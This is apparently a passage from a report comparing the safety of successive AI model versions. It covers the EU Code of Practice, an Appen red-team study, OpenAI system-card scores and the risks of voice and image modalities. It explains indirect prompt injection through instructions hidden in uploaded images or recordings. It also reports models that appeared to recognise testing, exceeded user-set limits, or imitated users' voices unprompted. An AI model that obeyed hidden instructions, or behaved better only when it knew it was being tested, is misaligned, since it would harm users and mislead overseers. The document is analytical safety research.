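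That chapter covers the most advanced models and their systemic risks, which are large-scale harms tied to what such models can do. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers must also look for other systemic risks.

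For any one of these risks, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
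3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

The second condition may look backwards because the benchmarks measure capabilities. A model that is less able to help with a cyberattack counts as safer. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's unofficial web edition, makes this explicit by mentioning both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.

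Most new flagship models would probably fail this condition, because greater capability is the usual reason for releasing them. The provision suits a smaller model released alongside a larger one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains several Claude models at once, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. When a user's default model changes from one flagship to a stronger one, the user should not assume that the new model has met this condition.

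A model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as the reference model without having passed the chapter's full risk assessment. Any later model must have gone through that assessment with an acceptable result. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

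A developer whose model qualifies may skip several things:

- evaluation by independent outside experts before release, for the risk in question;
- free access for outside evaluators after release, again for that risk;
- the six-monthly update of its safety report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, if the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified;
- publication of a summary of that report.

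The developer must still explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions. But it makes the comparison itself, and if its claim succeeds, it no longer has to involve the outside evaluators who would be best placed to find a mistake.

Of the four readings, the Code comes closest to the one that requires safety in every harm category. A developer compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a lower risk of cyberattacks can't offset a higher risk of biological weapons. The Code also partly fits the worst-case reading, since the four listed risks are all extreme and the first condition concerns new routes to disaster. None of the conditions requires a comparison between groups of users. They also don't require a count of negative flips, so two models with equal benchmark scores could fail on different prompts.

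The conditions also leave out many harms that matter to chat app users. Samwald and colleagues do include public mental health among the examples that developers must consider when looking for systemic risks. An update like the sycophantic GPT-4o could therefore fall under the Code, but only if the developer concluded that the risk was systemic.

### Which flips should count

Developers can fairly object that no update could pass a test that forbids all flips. With enough prompts, even an unchanged model would fail, because its answers vary randomly. Such a rule would also block valuable repairs, such as the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, which may well have introduced a few flips. The Code avoids this problem by allowing changes that don't materially increase risk.

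A better test would weight each flip by the harm it could do:

Weighted change = total severity of fixed failures − total severity of new failures

Suppose that a minor failure in the earlier example scores 1 point and potentially fatal advice scores 100. The 70 fixes remove 70 points, but the 40 flips add 139, because 39 are minor and one is potentially fatal. The update fails by 69 points. It would have passed by 30 if all the flips had been minor.

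Severity alone doesn't determine who should bear the new failures. Even if all the failures were equally minor, the small group would still lose 33 safe answers while everyone else gained 63. One could defend that trade because more people benefit than lose. But the group gets few of the benefits, and its members may meet the new failures repeatedly because they tend to ask similar questions. The case for protecting them is stronger if they can't return to the old version or are too distressed to notice a bad answer. A developer could limit how far any group's results may fall, regardless of the average.

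Both kinds of weighting require value judgements. Developers should publish their weights before testing, because a developer that chose them after seeing the results could make almost any update pass. Group limits also produce false alarms. If a developer checks 20 groups independently and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Repeating any failed check with new prompts would help, because a real decline should show up again and a chance result usually won't.

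## How successive multimodal versions compare in safety tests

Few published tests of premise (C) cover more than one modality and have someone other than the developer grade the answers. A February 2026 study by researchers at Appen, which sells training data and human ratings to AI developers, does both.

### The Appen study

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four models with their successors, using 726 prompts written by 26 red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Of these prompts, 334 concerned illegal activity, 256 unethical behaviour and 136 disinformation.

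Half of the prompts were text only, and half combined text with a still image. Each image prompt had a text-only version that made the same request, so any difference in the responses should come from the image. Some image prompts had the harmful words inside the picture, some paired a harmless picture with a harmful request, and others paired a harmful picture with harmless words.

The researchers sent every prompt to every model through its API. Native speakers of US English rated each answer from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had produced it. They gave 82,256 ratings. A refusal counted as a 1, and raters also marked it as a refusal.

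The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer:

| Developer | Model | With images | Text only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
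| Mistral | Pixtral Large | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Alibaba | Qwen Omni | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Attacks with images succeeded three times as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o. Text-only attacks succeeded slightly less often on GPT-5, so a text-only test would have made it look like the safer model. The success rate of attacks on Claude rose for both kinds of prompt, though Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest overall rate of the four newer models. The overall rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell.

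The OpenAI pair matters most because ChatGPT users experienced that change when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. The other pairs are less direct successions. Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, not simply an update of it, and Anthropic released other Sonnet models between 3.5 and 4.5.

### Problems with the study

The paper's figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent. The appendix table gives the rates shown above, but the results section gives 0.067 with images and 0.043 with text. If the 0.043 figure is right, text attacks succeeded six times as often with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o, whereas the table shows them succeeding slightly less often.

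The paper's rating counts support the table. Raters found at least some harm in 2,281 of their 11,852 ratings of GPT-4o, or 19%. The table's two rates for the model average about 19%, while those in the results section average less than 6%. But the table also gives Claude Sonnet 3.5 an overall rate of 0.09, when the counts work out at nearly 0.11.

The two generations also had different raters, with seventeen people rating the older models and twelve rating the newer ones. Apparently nobody rated both, since one of the paper's statistical analyses lists 29 participants, the sum of the two panels. Some of the change between generations could therefore come from the change in raters.

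Two of the four model families improved, which would not have happened if the second panel had been stricter about everything. But the panel could have been stricter only about borderline answers. The share of "mildly harmful" ratings rose in three of the four families, and raters most often disagreed over whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful. Asking the second panel to rate a sample of the old answers would have shown how much of the change came from the raters.

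Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates how harmful each AI model's answers were, allowing for harsh raters and difficult prompts. They acknowledge that the fitting did not fully converge, meaning that the computer's repeated adjustments had not settled on the best-fitting estimates. The estimates match the table on GPT-5, which comes out worse with images and better with text, but they add little support because of this problem. The attack success rates are unaffected because they are simple proportions.

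The study also tested only single messages in English and used only still images. The paper doesn't specify which version of GPT-4o it compared with GPT-5. Several versions shared that name, including the sycophantic one from April 2025.

### How harmful the answers were

The rating counts show that any rating above 1 was treated as a successful attack, including "mildly harmful", which the rating guide defines as having a minor, negligible impact. An answer that one rater found mildly harmful therefore counts as much as one that could lead to someone's death.

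Raising the bar changes the result for GPT-5. The percentages below come from the paper's rating counts, with image and text prompts combined:

| Model | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
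| Pixtral 12B | 62.4% | 53.4% | 37.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9% | 43.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 33.9% | 26.9% | 18.2% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o only in "mildly harmful" ratings, which rose from 4.0% to 13.9%. "Extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%, so someone who cares mainly about severe harm would conclude that GPT-5 was safer. But these figures combine text and image prompts, so severe harm could have risen for images while falling for text.

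Claude's increase is harder to dismiss, because Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 3.5 at all three thresholds. Only "extremely harmful" ratings fell, from 1.8% to 1.5%. On these prompts, premise (C) fails for users who moved from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, unless the change of raters explains the difference.

### From refusing to answering within limits

GPT-4o got many of its good ratings by declining to answer. In 63% of its ratings, raters marked the response as a default refusal, meaning a generic reply such as "I can't help with that", compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. For image prompts alone, the paper's statistical estimate of the chance of a default refusal was 0.834 for GPT-4o and 0.0004 for GPT-5.

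This reflects a change in OpenAI's safety training, which for all the GPT-5 models used a method it calls safe-completions. Earlier safety training mostly taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. If a user asks about a recreational drug, the model might explain its effects and dangers but not how to make it.

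Replacing refusals with careful answers can raise a model's harm score even when the model has become better at avoiding danger. A refusal almost always gets a 1. Most raters will also give a 1 to an answer about a drug's effects, but some will give it a 2 because they think even that much information is unwise. Over thousands of answers, those occasional 2s can raise the score.

The counts fit this explanation for GPT-5. Default refusals fell by 62 percentage points, but harmful ratings rose by only 7, so most of the answers that replaced refusals must have seemed harmless to raters. Excluding refusals, 52% of the ratings of GPT-4o's answers were harmful, compared with 27% for GPT-5's. This comparison is rough because the prompts GPT-4o answered were not a random sample.

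The drop in refusals is a weaker explanation for Claude's rise in harmful ratings, because its default refusals fell only from 13% to about 1%. This drop could account for the whole rise only if about three quarters of the lost refusals had become harmful answers. Among Claude's responses that weren't refusals, the harmful share still rose from 12% to 19%.

Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to high refusal rates, but their counts don't support that, since GPT-4o refused about five times as often as Sonnet 3.5 and still got worse ratings. Claude may have declined requests in longer, more specific replies that raters did not mark as default refusals.

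Whether fewer refusals make users safer depends on who is asking. A parent whose child has swallowed pills is better off with a careful answer than with a refusal. Someone planning harm might learn something from the same answer and get the rest through follow-up questions, which a study of single messages can't detect. The Appen results are good evidence that GPT-5 gave more borderline answers than GPT-4o, but weak evidence that it was more dangerous.

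### Why a developer's tests can give the opposite result

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 showed "substantial improvements" in resisting misuse. That claim and the finding that an attack success rate rose from 0.19 to 0.27 could both be correct, although they seem to conflict.

OpenAI's and Appen's results differ partly because they use different metrics. OpenAI's main measure, `not_unsafe`, is the share of answers that do not break its content policies. Suppose that an old model gives 15 seriously harmful answers to 100 prompts and refuses the other 85. A new model gives 8 seriously harmful answers, 20 mildly harmful ones that the policies allow and 72 harmless ones. OpenAI's score improves from 0.85 to 0.92, but Appen's attack success rate, which also counts the mildly harmful answers, worsens from 0.15 to 0.28.

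The graders also answer different questions. One of Appen's sample prompts, which the researchers filed under disinformation, asked the model to expand a political meme into an argument for voting for a candidate. A member of the public might see some harm in a model doing that, while someone applying a developer's policy has to decide only whether the rules forbid it.

The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. Appen used one fixed set for both generations, whereas OpenAI builds its hardest tests around real conversations in which its existing models did poorly. That is a sensible way to find problems, but it can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Because answers vary between attempts, even the old model would probably do a little better if retested on prompts it had recently failed. A fair comparison would also include prompts on which the old model had done well. Without them,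 the test can't detect many negative flips, where the new model fails a prompt that the old one passed.

Both organisations also have a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI sells the models it tests, and Appen sells the kind of human evaluation that its study recommends.

### OpenAI's default models, version by version

OpenAI's system cards cover far more versions than the Appen study. Their scores are more useful for comparing versions than for estimating everyday risk, partly because OpenAI tests the models without ChatGPT's extra filters.

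GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant in some categories. OpenAI reported that the Instant model's share of acceptable answers fell from 0.897 to 0.802 on hate, from 0.836 to 0.770 on harassment and from 0.853 to 0.827 on illicit requests. It rose by about one percentage point on sexual content and on extremism. The slower Thinking model improved in the same release, from 0.749 to 0.859 on harassment and from 0.856 to 0.953 on illicit requests.

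Whether the falls could be due to chance depends on the number of prompts. By a standard calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent, the fall on hate would be distinguishable from chance if the test had more than about 110 prompts. The fall on harassment would require about 280, and the fall on illicit requests about 1,500. The fall on hate is therefore the most likely to be real, while the fall on illicit requests could easily be noise.

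For 2026 there is a longer run of comparable scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's update to ChatGPT, includes results for four earlier versions of the Instant model alongside the two that replaced it. Free users got Luna, and Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol. A selection of the scores, where higher is better:

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | 5.5, May update | 5.5, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
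|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
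| Extremism, with images | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| Self-harm, with images | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.894 | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.909 |

Five of these eight scores rose from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, with large gains on self-harm. However, the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 21 points below its predecessor on gore, and the May update recovered most of the loss. Until that update, ChatGPT users had a default model that was clearly worse on gore than the previous one.

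OpenAI identifies which differences between the June update and August's models are statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce a gap so large. In the single-message text tests, Sol's falls on gore and sexual content are significant, as is Luna's improvement on gore. Sol's fall on extremism (0.943 to 0.906) and its gain on non-violent illicit behaviour (0.987 to 0.997) are not significant. Since the six-point fall on gore is significant, the earlier 21-point fall on the same test almost certainly was too.

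OpenAI adds a filter in ChatGPT to block graphic sexual content, so part of Sol's decline may never reach users. It further restricts sexual content and gore for people it believes are under 18.

### When "no significant difference" means little

The fall in the extremism score may reflect a difference of only two prompts. The six extremism scores in the text test exactly match those possible with a set of 53 prompts, with Sol handling 48 acceptably and the June update 50. OpenAI may have used a larger set, but the match suggests a small one.

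A difference of two prompts could easily be due to chance, but the test has too few prompts to show that the models are equally safe. Again assuming independence, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 6. Premise (C) requires evidence that the new model is at least as safe, which a test too small to detect a decline can't provide.

OpenAI's tests for users under 18 have the same problem. The score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 for the June update to 0.808 for Sol, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences in this set of tests. A drop of similar size might not be statistically significant either.

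Small changes can also add up over several releases, and OpenAI mostly compares each model with the one directly before it. On image prompts about extremism, OpenAI found Sol to be on a par with the June update and described Luna's result as a minor regression of low statistical significance. But 1.1% of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers were unacceptable, compared with 5.0% for Sol and 7.0% for Luna, both August models. Comparing each new model with both its predecessor and the best earlier model would make such declines easier to notice.

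The most worrying result in the August card is that unacceptable replies about self-harm in long conversations rose from 3.3% with the June update to 9.9% with Sol, an increase that OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI measures this by simulating users who keep pushing and letting each conversation develop according to the model's replies. Scores on the ordinary self-harm test, which grades a single reply, hardly changed (0.937 to 0.934), so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

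OpenAI released the model anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried Sol with real users, and that it would investigate the disagreement between the two kinds of evidence. The trial is reassuring because it involved real conversations, but dangerous conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary traffic, so a trial has to be very large, or target them specifically, to detect a change. OpenAI doesn't give the trial's size in the card.

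### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. A model that improves on both counts hasn't raised its safety score simply by refusing more. But we can't infer much from this result about the lighter GPT-6 models, such as Luna. OpenAI added information on GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the system card on 22 September. Published comparisons can also change. On the same day, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly.

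Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits set by the user. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI did release, failed 4.3% of the time in a stress test of how safely it operates a computer, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol. Decisions to hold back models like Astra support premise (C), because they stop some of the worse versions from reaching users. Others still get through, as the first GPT-5.5 Instant showed.

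In OpenAI's tests for users under 18, the chat version of GPT-6.2 followed the safety rules much more often than GPT-6, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2*. Compliance rose from 77.1% to 94.3% in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and from 77.2% to 92.9% in those about eating disorders. Errors on medical, legal and financial questions stayed at about the level of GPT-6 Sol.

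Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that GPT-6.2 did better than GPT-6 Sol on harmful prompts that combine text with an image, except for a small decline on extremism. Extremism was also the image category that fell most between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6. Two small declines in the same category don't prove a trend, particularly as the tests may have changed in between, but they justify a closer look.

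GPT-6.2 also refuses slightly more legitimate requests than its predecessor, so part of its improvement could come from extra caution, the reverse of what happened between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The increase is small, so it probably doesn't explain gains of 15 points or more.

The score on OpenAI's internal test of image understanding rose from 47.4% to 71.7%, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). This result does not show whether the model is safer. A model that understands pictures better may be more likely to recognise a harmful request inside one, but it may also be better at carrying the request out. A safety test is needed to determine which effect is stronger.

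Results on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, depend on which version of GPT-6.2 a person uses. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for Work, Codex and the API on 17 November, six days before the chat version. It disclosed then that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in testing and that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog thezvi, judged that the adjustment partly mitigated the problem. The chat version is a variant of GPT-6.2 Sol, and according to Geekweek, OpenAI found it clearly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Sol. Subscribers who use both ordinary chats and Codex therefore use two versions of GPT-6.2 with separate safety records.

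OpenAI also reported in the 17 November card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how safe it is in use, and a comparison with a predecessor that recognises tests less often will be biased in its favour. OpenAI did not report this about the chat version, and signs of recognition don't by themselves show that the scores are inflated.

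The published scores are not a reliable guide for subscribers who must leave GPT-5.6 in December. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, because prompts, policies and graders change. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance among users under 18. A direct comparison with the November scores would make GPT-6 much worse than GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 slightly better than GPT-5.6. GPT-6 may have been less safe for teenagers on this measure, or the November test may have been harder.

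According to Geekweek, OpenAI also describes GPT-6.2 as the safest overall of the chat models it has deployed. That would mean it is safer than GPT-5.6 on average, but not necessarily in every respect.

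## Risks that come with a new modality

A side-by-side test of two versions works only for tasks that both can do. When a new version adds a modality, the old one may have no score on tasks that use it, so the tests that support premise (C) for text can't support it for the new modality.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is a well-documented example. Its predecessors handled text and images, and GPT-4o could also take in sound and answer in speech, using one neural network for everything. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reported no risks from text and images beyond those the company had described for earlier models, and most of the safety work concerned speech.

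### The delayed release of speech

When GPT-4o launched, users could send it text and images but received only text. OpenAI said the other modalities needed more work on infrastructure, usability and safety. In June it postponed a small trial of speech by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content.

More than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Ten people tested single exchanges on an early version in the first phase, and 65 held live conversations through the iPhone app in the last. OpenAI then released the speech feature, called Advanced Voice Mode, to a limited group of ChatGPT users. It instructed the model not to sing at all, as a precaution against reproducing copyrighted music.

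People who switched to GPT-4o in May did so well before they could talk to it by voice. Until then, their own conversations could not expose them to any remaining problems with its speech.

### Imitating, recognising and judging voices

If a model can produce many voices, someone could give it a short recording of a person and have it speak in that person's voice, for instance to commit fraud. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o also imitated the voice of the user it was talking to without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices, made with voice actors, and added a filter that checks the audio as the model speaks and blocks it if the voice doesn't match the preset.

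OpenAI tested the filter on other preset voices, a range of human voices, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The filter caught every meaningful deviation, and OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. But OpenAI didn't say how many samples it used, and a filter that misses about 1% of deviations could still get a perfect score on 300 clips.

GPT-4o could also recognise people by their voices, which threatens the privacy of anyone on a recording. OpenAI trained it to refuse requests to identify a speaker unless the words themselves reveal who is speaking. The model is still allowed to identify famous quotations, so if a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, it should name Abraham Lincoln.

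Users may also ask the model to guess things about a speaker from their voice. Sound alone can't reveal someone's intelligence or religion, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions about those traits. An accent is audible, so the model should answer questions about it, but cautiously.

| What OpenAI measured | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Filter catches a voice other than the preset one | No figure | 100% |
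| Model refuses to identify a speaker by voice when it should | 83% | 98% |
| Model answers an identification request when it should | 70% | 83% |
| Model responds properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

The "before" column describes an early version of GPT-4o, not the model that users were leaving, so the figures show that the safety training worked but not that anyone became safer by switching. The last row also combines two kinds of mistake. Guessing at a speaker's religion and refusing to discuss an accent both lower a model's score, though only the guess is likely to hurt anybody.

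### Harmful answers and emotional reliance

OpenAI reused its text tests to check whether GPT-4o would produce disallowed content in speech, such as spoken instructions for a crime. It turned the prompts into speech with Voice Engine, its own speech generator, played them to GPT-4o and graded transcripts of the replies. Answers were acceptable 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. OpenAI called this strong transfer from text to speech, which seems fair, although the share of unacceptable answers was higher in speech, at 7% compared with 5%. OpenAI gave no figure for speech before the safety training.

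OpenAI also ran its existing moderation filter on transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked the most serious categories. It was stricter about erotic and violent speech, because hearing such material may affect people more than reading it. When a user asked for either kind, OpenAI blocked the reply as soon as the filter detected the request in the user's transcript.

Synthetic speech is easier to understand than a person talking in a noisy place such as a train. OpenAI tried 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries and found no difference in the model's safety behaviour. However, it saw anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions made the model less safe. It had not measured this effect, and its remedies were at an early stage or still in development.

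A transcript also leaves out how the model delivers an answer. Red teamers worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an emotional voice. In a study of political opinions with more than 3,800 people, GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of talking with a person. It is reassuring that GPT-4o was less persuasive than people, but the results don't show whether speech made it more persuasive than its own typed answers, which is the comparison that matters for someone moving from text to voice.

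OpenAI did not test for emotional reliance or score it. It noticed early users saying things like "This is our last day together" to the model. It thought these remarks seemed benign, but worried that a lifelike voice might lead people to trust the model too much or need other people less. It planned further research, and so released speech without knowing how common the problem would be.

### Why protection learned on text may not carry over

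A model converts every input, whether typed, spoken or drawn, into lists of numbers. Safety training teaches it to respond in certain ways to patterns in those numbers. If a spoken request produces patterns similar to those of the same request typed, a refusal learned on text will probably carry over. An echo in the audio or an unusual picture can produce patterns that the training didn't cover, and then the model may answer a request it would have refused if it were typed.

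The gap between modalities can also change from one version to the next, as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in Ford and colleagues' study, so a developer has to measure transfer again for each version.

Filters have a different weakness, because each one can check only the input it receives. A filter that uses only transcripts can't detect that a speaker sounds like a child. If one filter checks a picture and another checks its caption, both may miss a threat made by the picture and caption together.

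A new modality sometimes requires changes to the written rules too. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to review infographics and other pictures the model had made in response to dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI already had a biological safety policy for text, but it wrote a version for images and applied it to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

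### Instructions hidden in uploads

When a user uploads a photo of a letter and asks for a summary, the model receives the request and the words in the photo as parts of the same input. Nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat the letter only as text to summarize. If the letter contains an instruction addressed to an AI system, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

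The harm depends on what else the model can do. A model that only chats may produce a misleading summary, while one with access to the user's email could send private information to a stranger. The user may have done no more than open a file or ask about a web page.

Each added modality creates another way to embed instructions in the content a model processes. Developers can train models to ignore commands in uploaded text, but like other training, this may not carry over to images or audio. People may also miss instructions written faintly in a picture or spoken briefly in the background of a recording.

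Content filters are a poor defence against hidden instructions because they check for prohibited material, and an instruction such as "Recommend this company" breaks no rule about violence or sex. OpenAI's image filters check uploads against its content policies, but the 2026 system cards for its image and voice models include no results on hidden instructions, so they don't show whether the newer models resist them better.

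### Newer voice models

Willison (2026), a software developer who had early access to the replacement for ChatGPT's voice model, writes that voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era in July 2026. Text users had been through several generations of models by then. That month, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. These models can listen and speak at the same time, and they pass harder questions to a text model.

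OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares them with the versions of Advanced Voice Mode they replaced. One set of prompts came from recordings that users had agreed to share, and OpenAI wrote the other to cover difficult cases, then converted it to speech. The scores for the paid version, where higher is better, include these:

| Test | Old model, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Old model, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
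|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Results on the synthetic prompts suggest large improvements in every category. On real prompts, the mental health score didn't improve and the emotional reliance score fell slightly, though OpenAI reports that the fall is not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that good results on clear, artificial cases may not carry over to real use, where people give more ambiguous cues and keep pushing over longer conversations.

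The result on emotional reliance deserves more attention than its size suggests, because the real-prompt test should favour the new models. Like OpenAI's hardest text tests, it targets the old models' weak spots. Even so, neither GPT-Live-1 nor the free version, which scored 0.78, did better than its predecessor.

These scores are for a voice model combined with a text model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the company will keep updating the text model (GPT-5.5 at launch). OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says developers can also connect the voice to another company's model, a pairing that the July tests don't cover.

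The evidence on imitation is more encouraging. Red teamers who tested GPT-Live for OpenAI without its outer filters found that it followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation by default. ChatGPT still offers only preset voices. Businesses using the API can apply for a custom voice, so protection there depends partly on how carefully OpenAI checks who is applying and whose voice it is.

### ChatGPT Images 2.5

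According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the model came out on 8 September and produces sharper details and more precise edits. The company's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* identifies greater realism as the new danger, because without safeguards it could allow more convincing deepfakes (fabricated images of real people and events), including political and sexual images.

OpenAI had described the new danger of version 2.0 in almost the same words five months earlier. In these cards, "new" means a more serious form of a known harm. Counting harmful images would not measure this increase in severity, because the same number of fakes could deceive more people.

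Most of the safety system carried over from version 2.0, with some additions. OpenAI now analyses an uploaded picture together with the request to catch malicious edits. A language model checks each request against the company's policies, where version 2.0 used text classifiers. Finished images carry a standard record of their origin and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind.

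OpenAI tested versions 2.0 and 2.5 on the same prompts written to produce prohibited images. With version 2.0, an unsafe image would have got past the safeguards 1.64% of the time. The rate was 1.41% for Flare, the faster variant of 2.5, and 1.09% for Sunburst, the more detailed one. Neither difference is statistically significant. The April card gives a lower figure for version 2.0, 0.87% (27 of 3,112 images), so a reader who compared the two cards would wrongly conclude that the model had become less safe.

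The test provides little information about the danger that OpenAI singled out. It records whether a prohibited image gets through, but not how believable the image is. It also groups compromising pictures of real people under "other", along with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

Version 2.5 was current for only two months. On 4 November OpenAI announced Images 2.6, which can also make short animations, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI warned that an animation's movement can break the rules even when every frame looks harmless, Arab48 (2026) reports. OpenAI added controls for animations, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

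### Who bears each risk

Some of these harms reach only the person using the new modality, while others can reach anyone.

| Risk | Uses the new modality | Moved, but only types | Kept the earlier model | Uses neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voice or realistic fake image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition or guesses from a recording | If on the recording | If on the recording | If on the recording | If on the recording |
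| Bad spoken answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Emotional reliance on a voice | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden instructions in an image or recording | Yes | No | Only in types of file the model accepts | If the user's account holds their data |

Users who move to the new model but only type are in the best position. They avoid the risks of talking to it and, according to OpenAI's 2024 findings, faced no added risk from GPT-4o's text. They lose this protection if they start talking, which a voice button in the same app makes easy. According to OpenAI, more than 150 million people a week were using features such as voice and dictation by July 2026.

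People who stay on the earlier model avoid bad spoken answers from the new one, but a stranger can still use the new model to call them in a relative's voice. The new model's safeguards against such fakes therefore matter even to people who have never opened the app. These people can't choose a safer setting, and they may not know the model exists.

The table shows only direct harm. If someone follows a dangerous spoken instruction, other people may suffer too, and a user's growing attachment to a voice can affect their family.

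### What a combined model adds

Speech and image generators existed long before one model combined them, so some of the combined model's risks may not be new. There is a strong case for this with deliberate voice cloning, a danger OpenAI itself described as very similar to that of Voice Engine. Harmful spoken answers were also possible before GPT-4o, because ChatGPT's first voice mode used one model to transcribe the user, a second to write the answer and a third to read it aloud.

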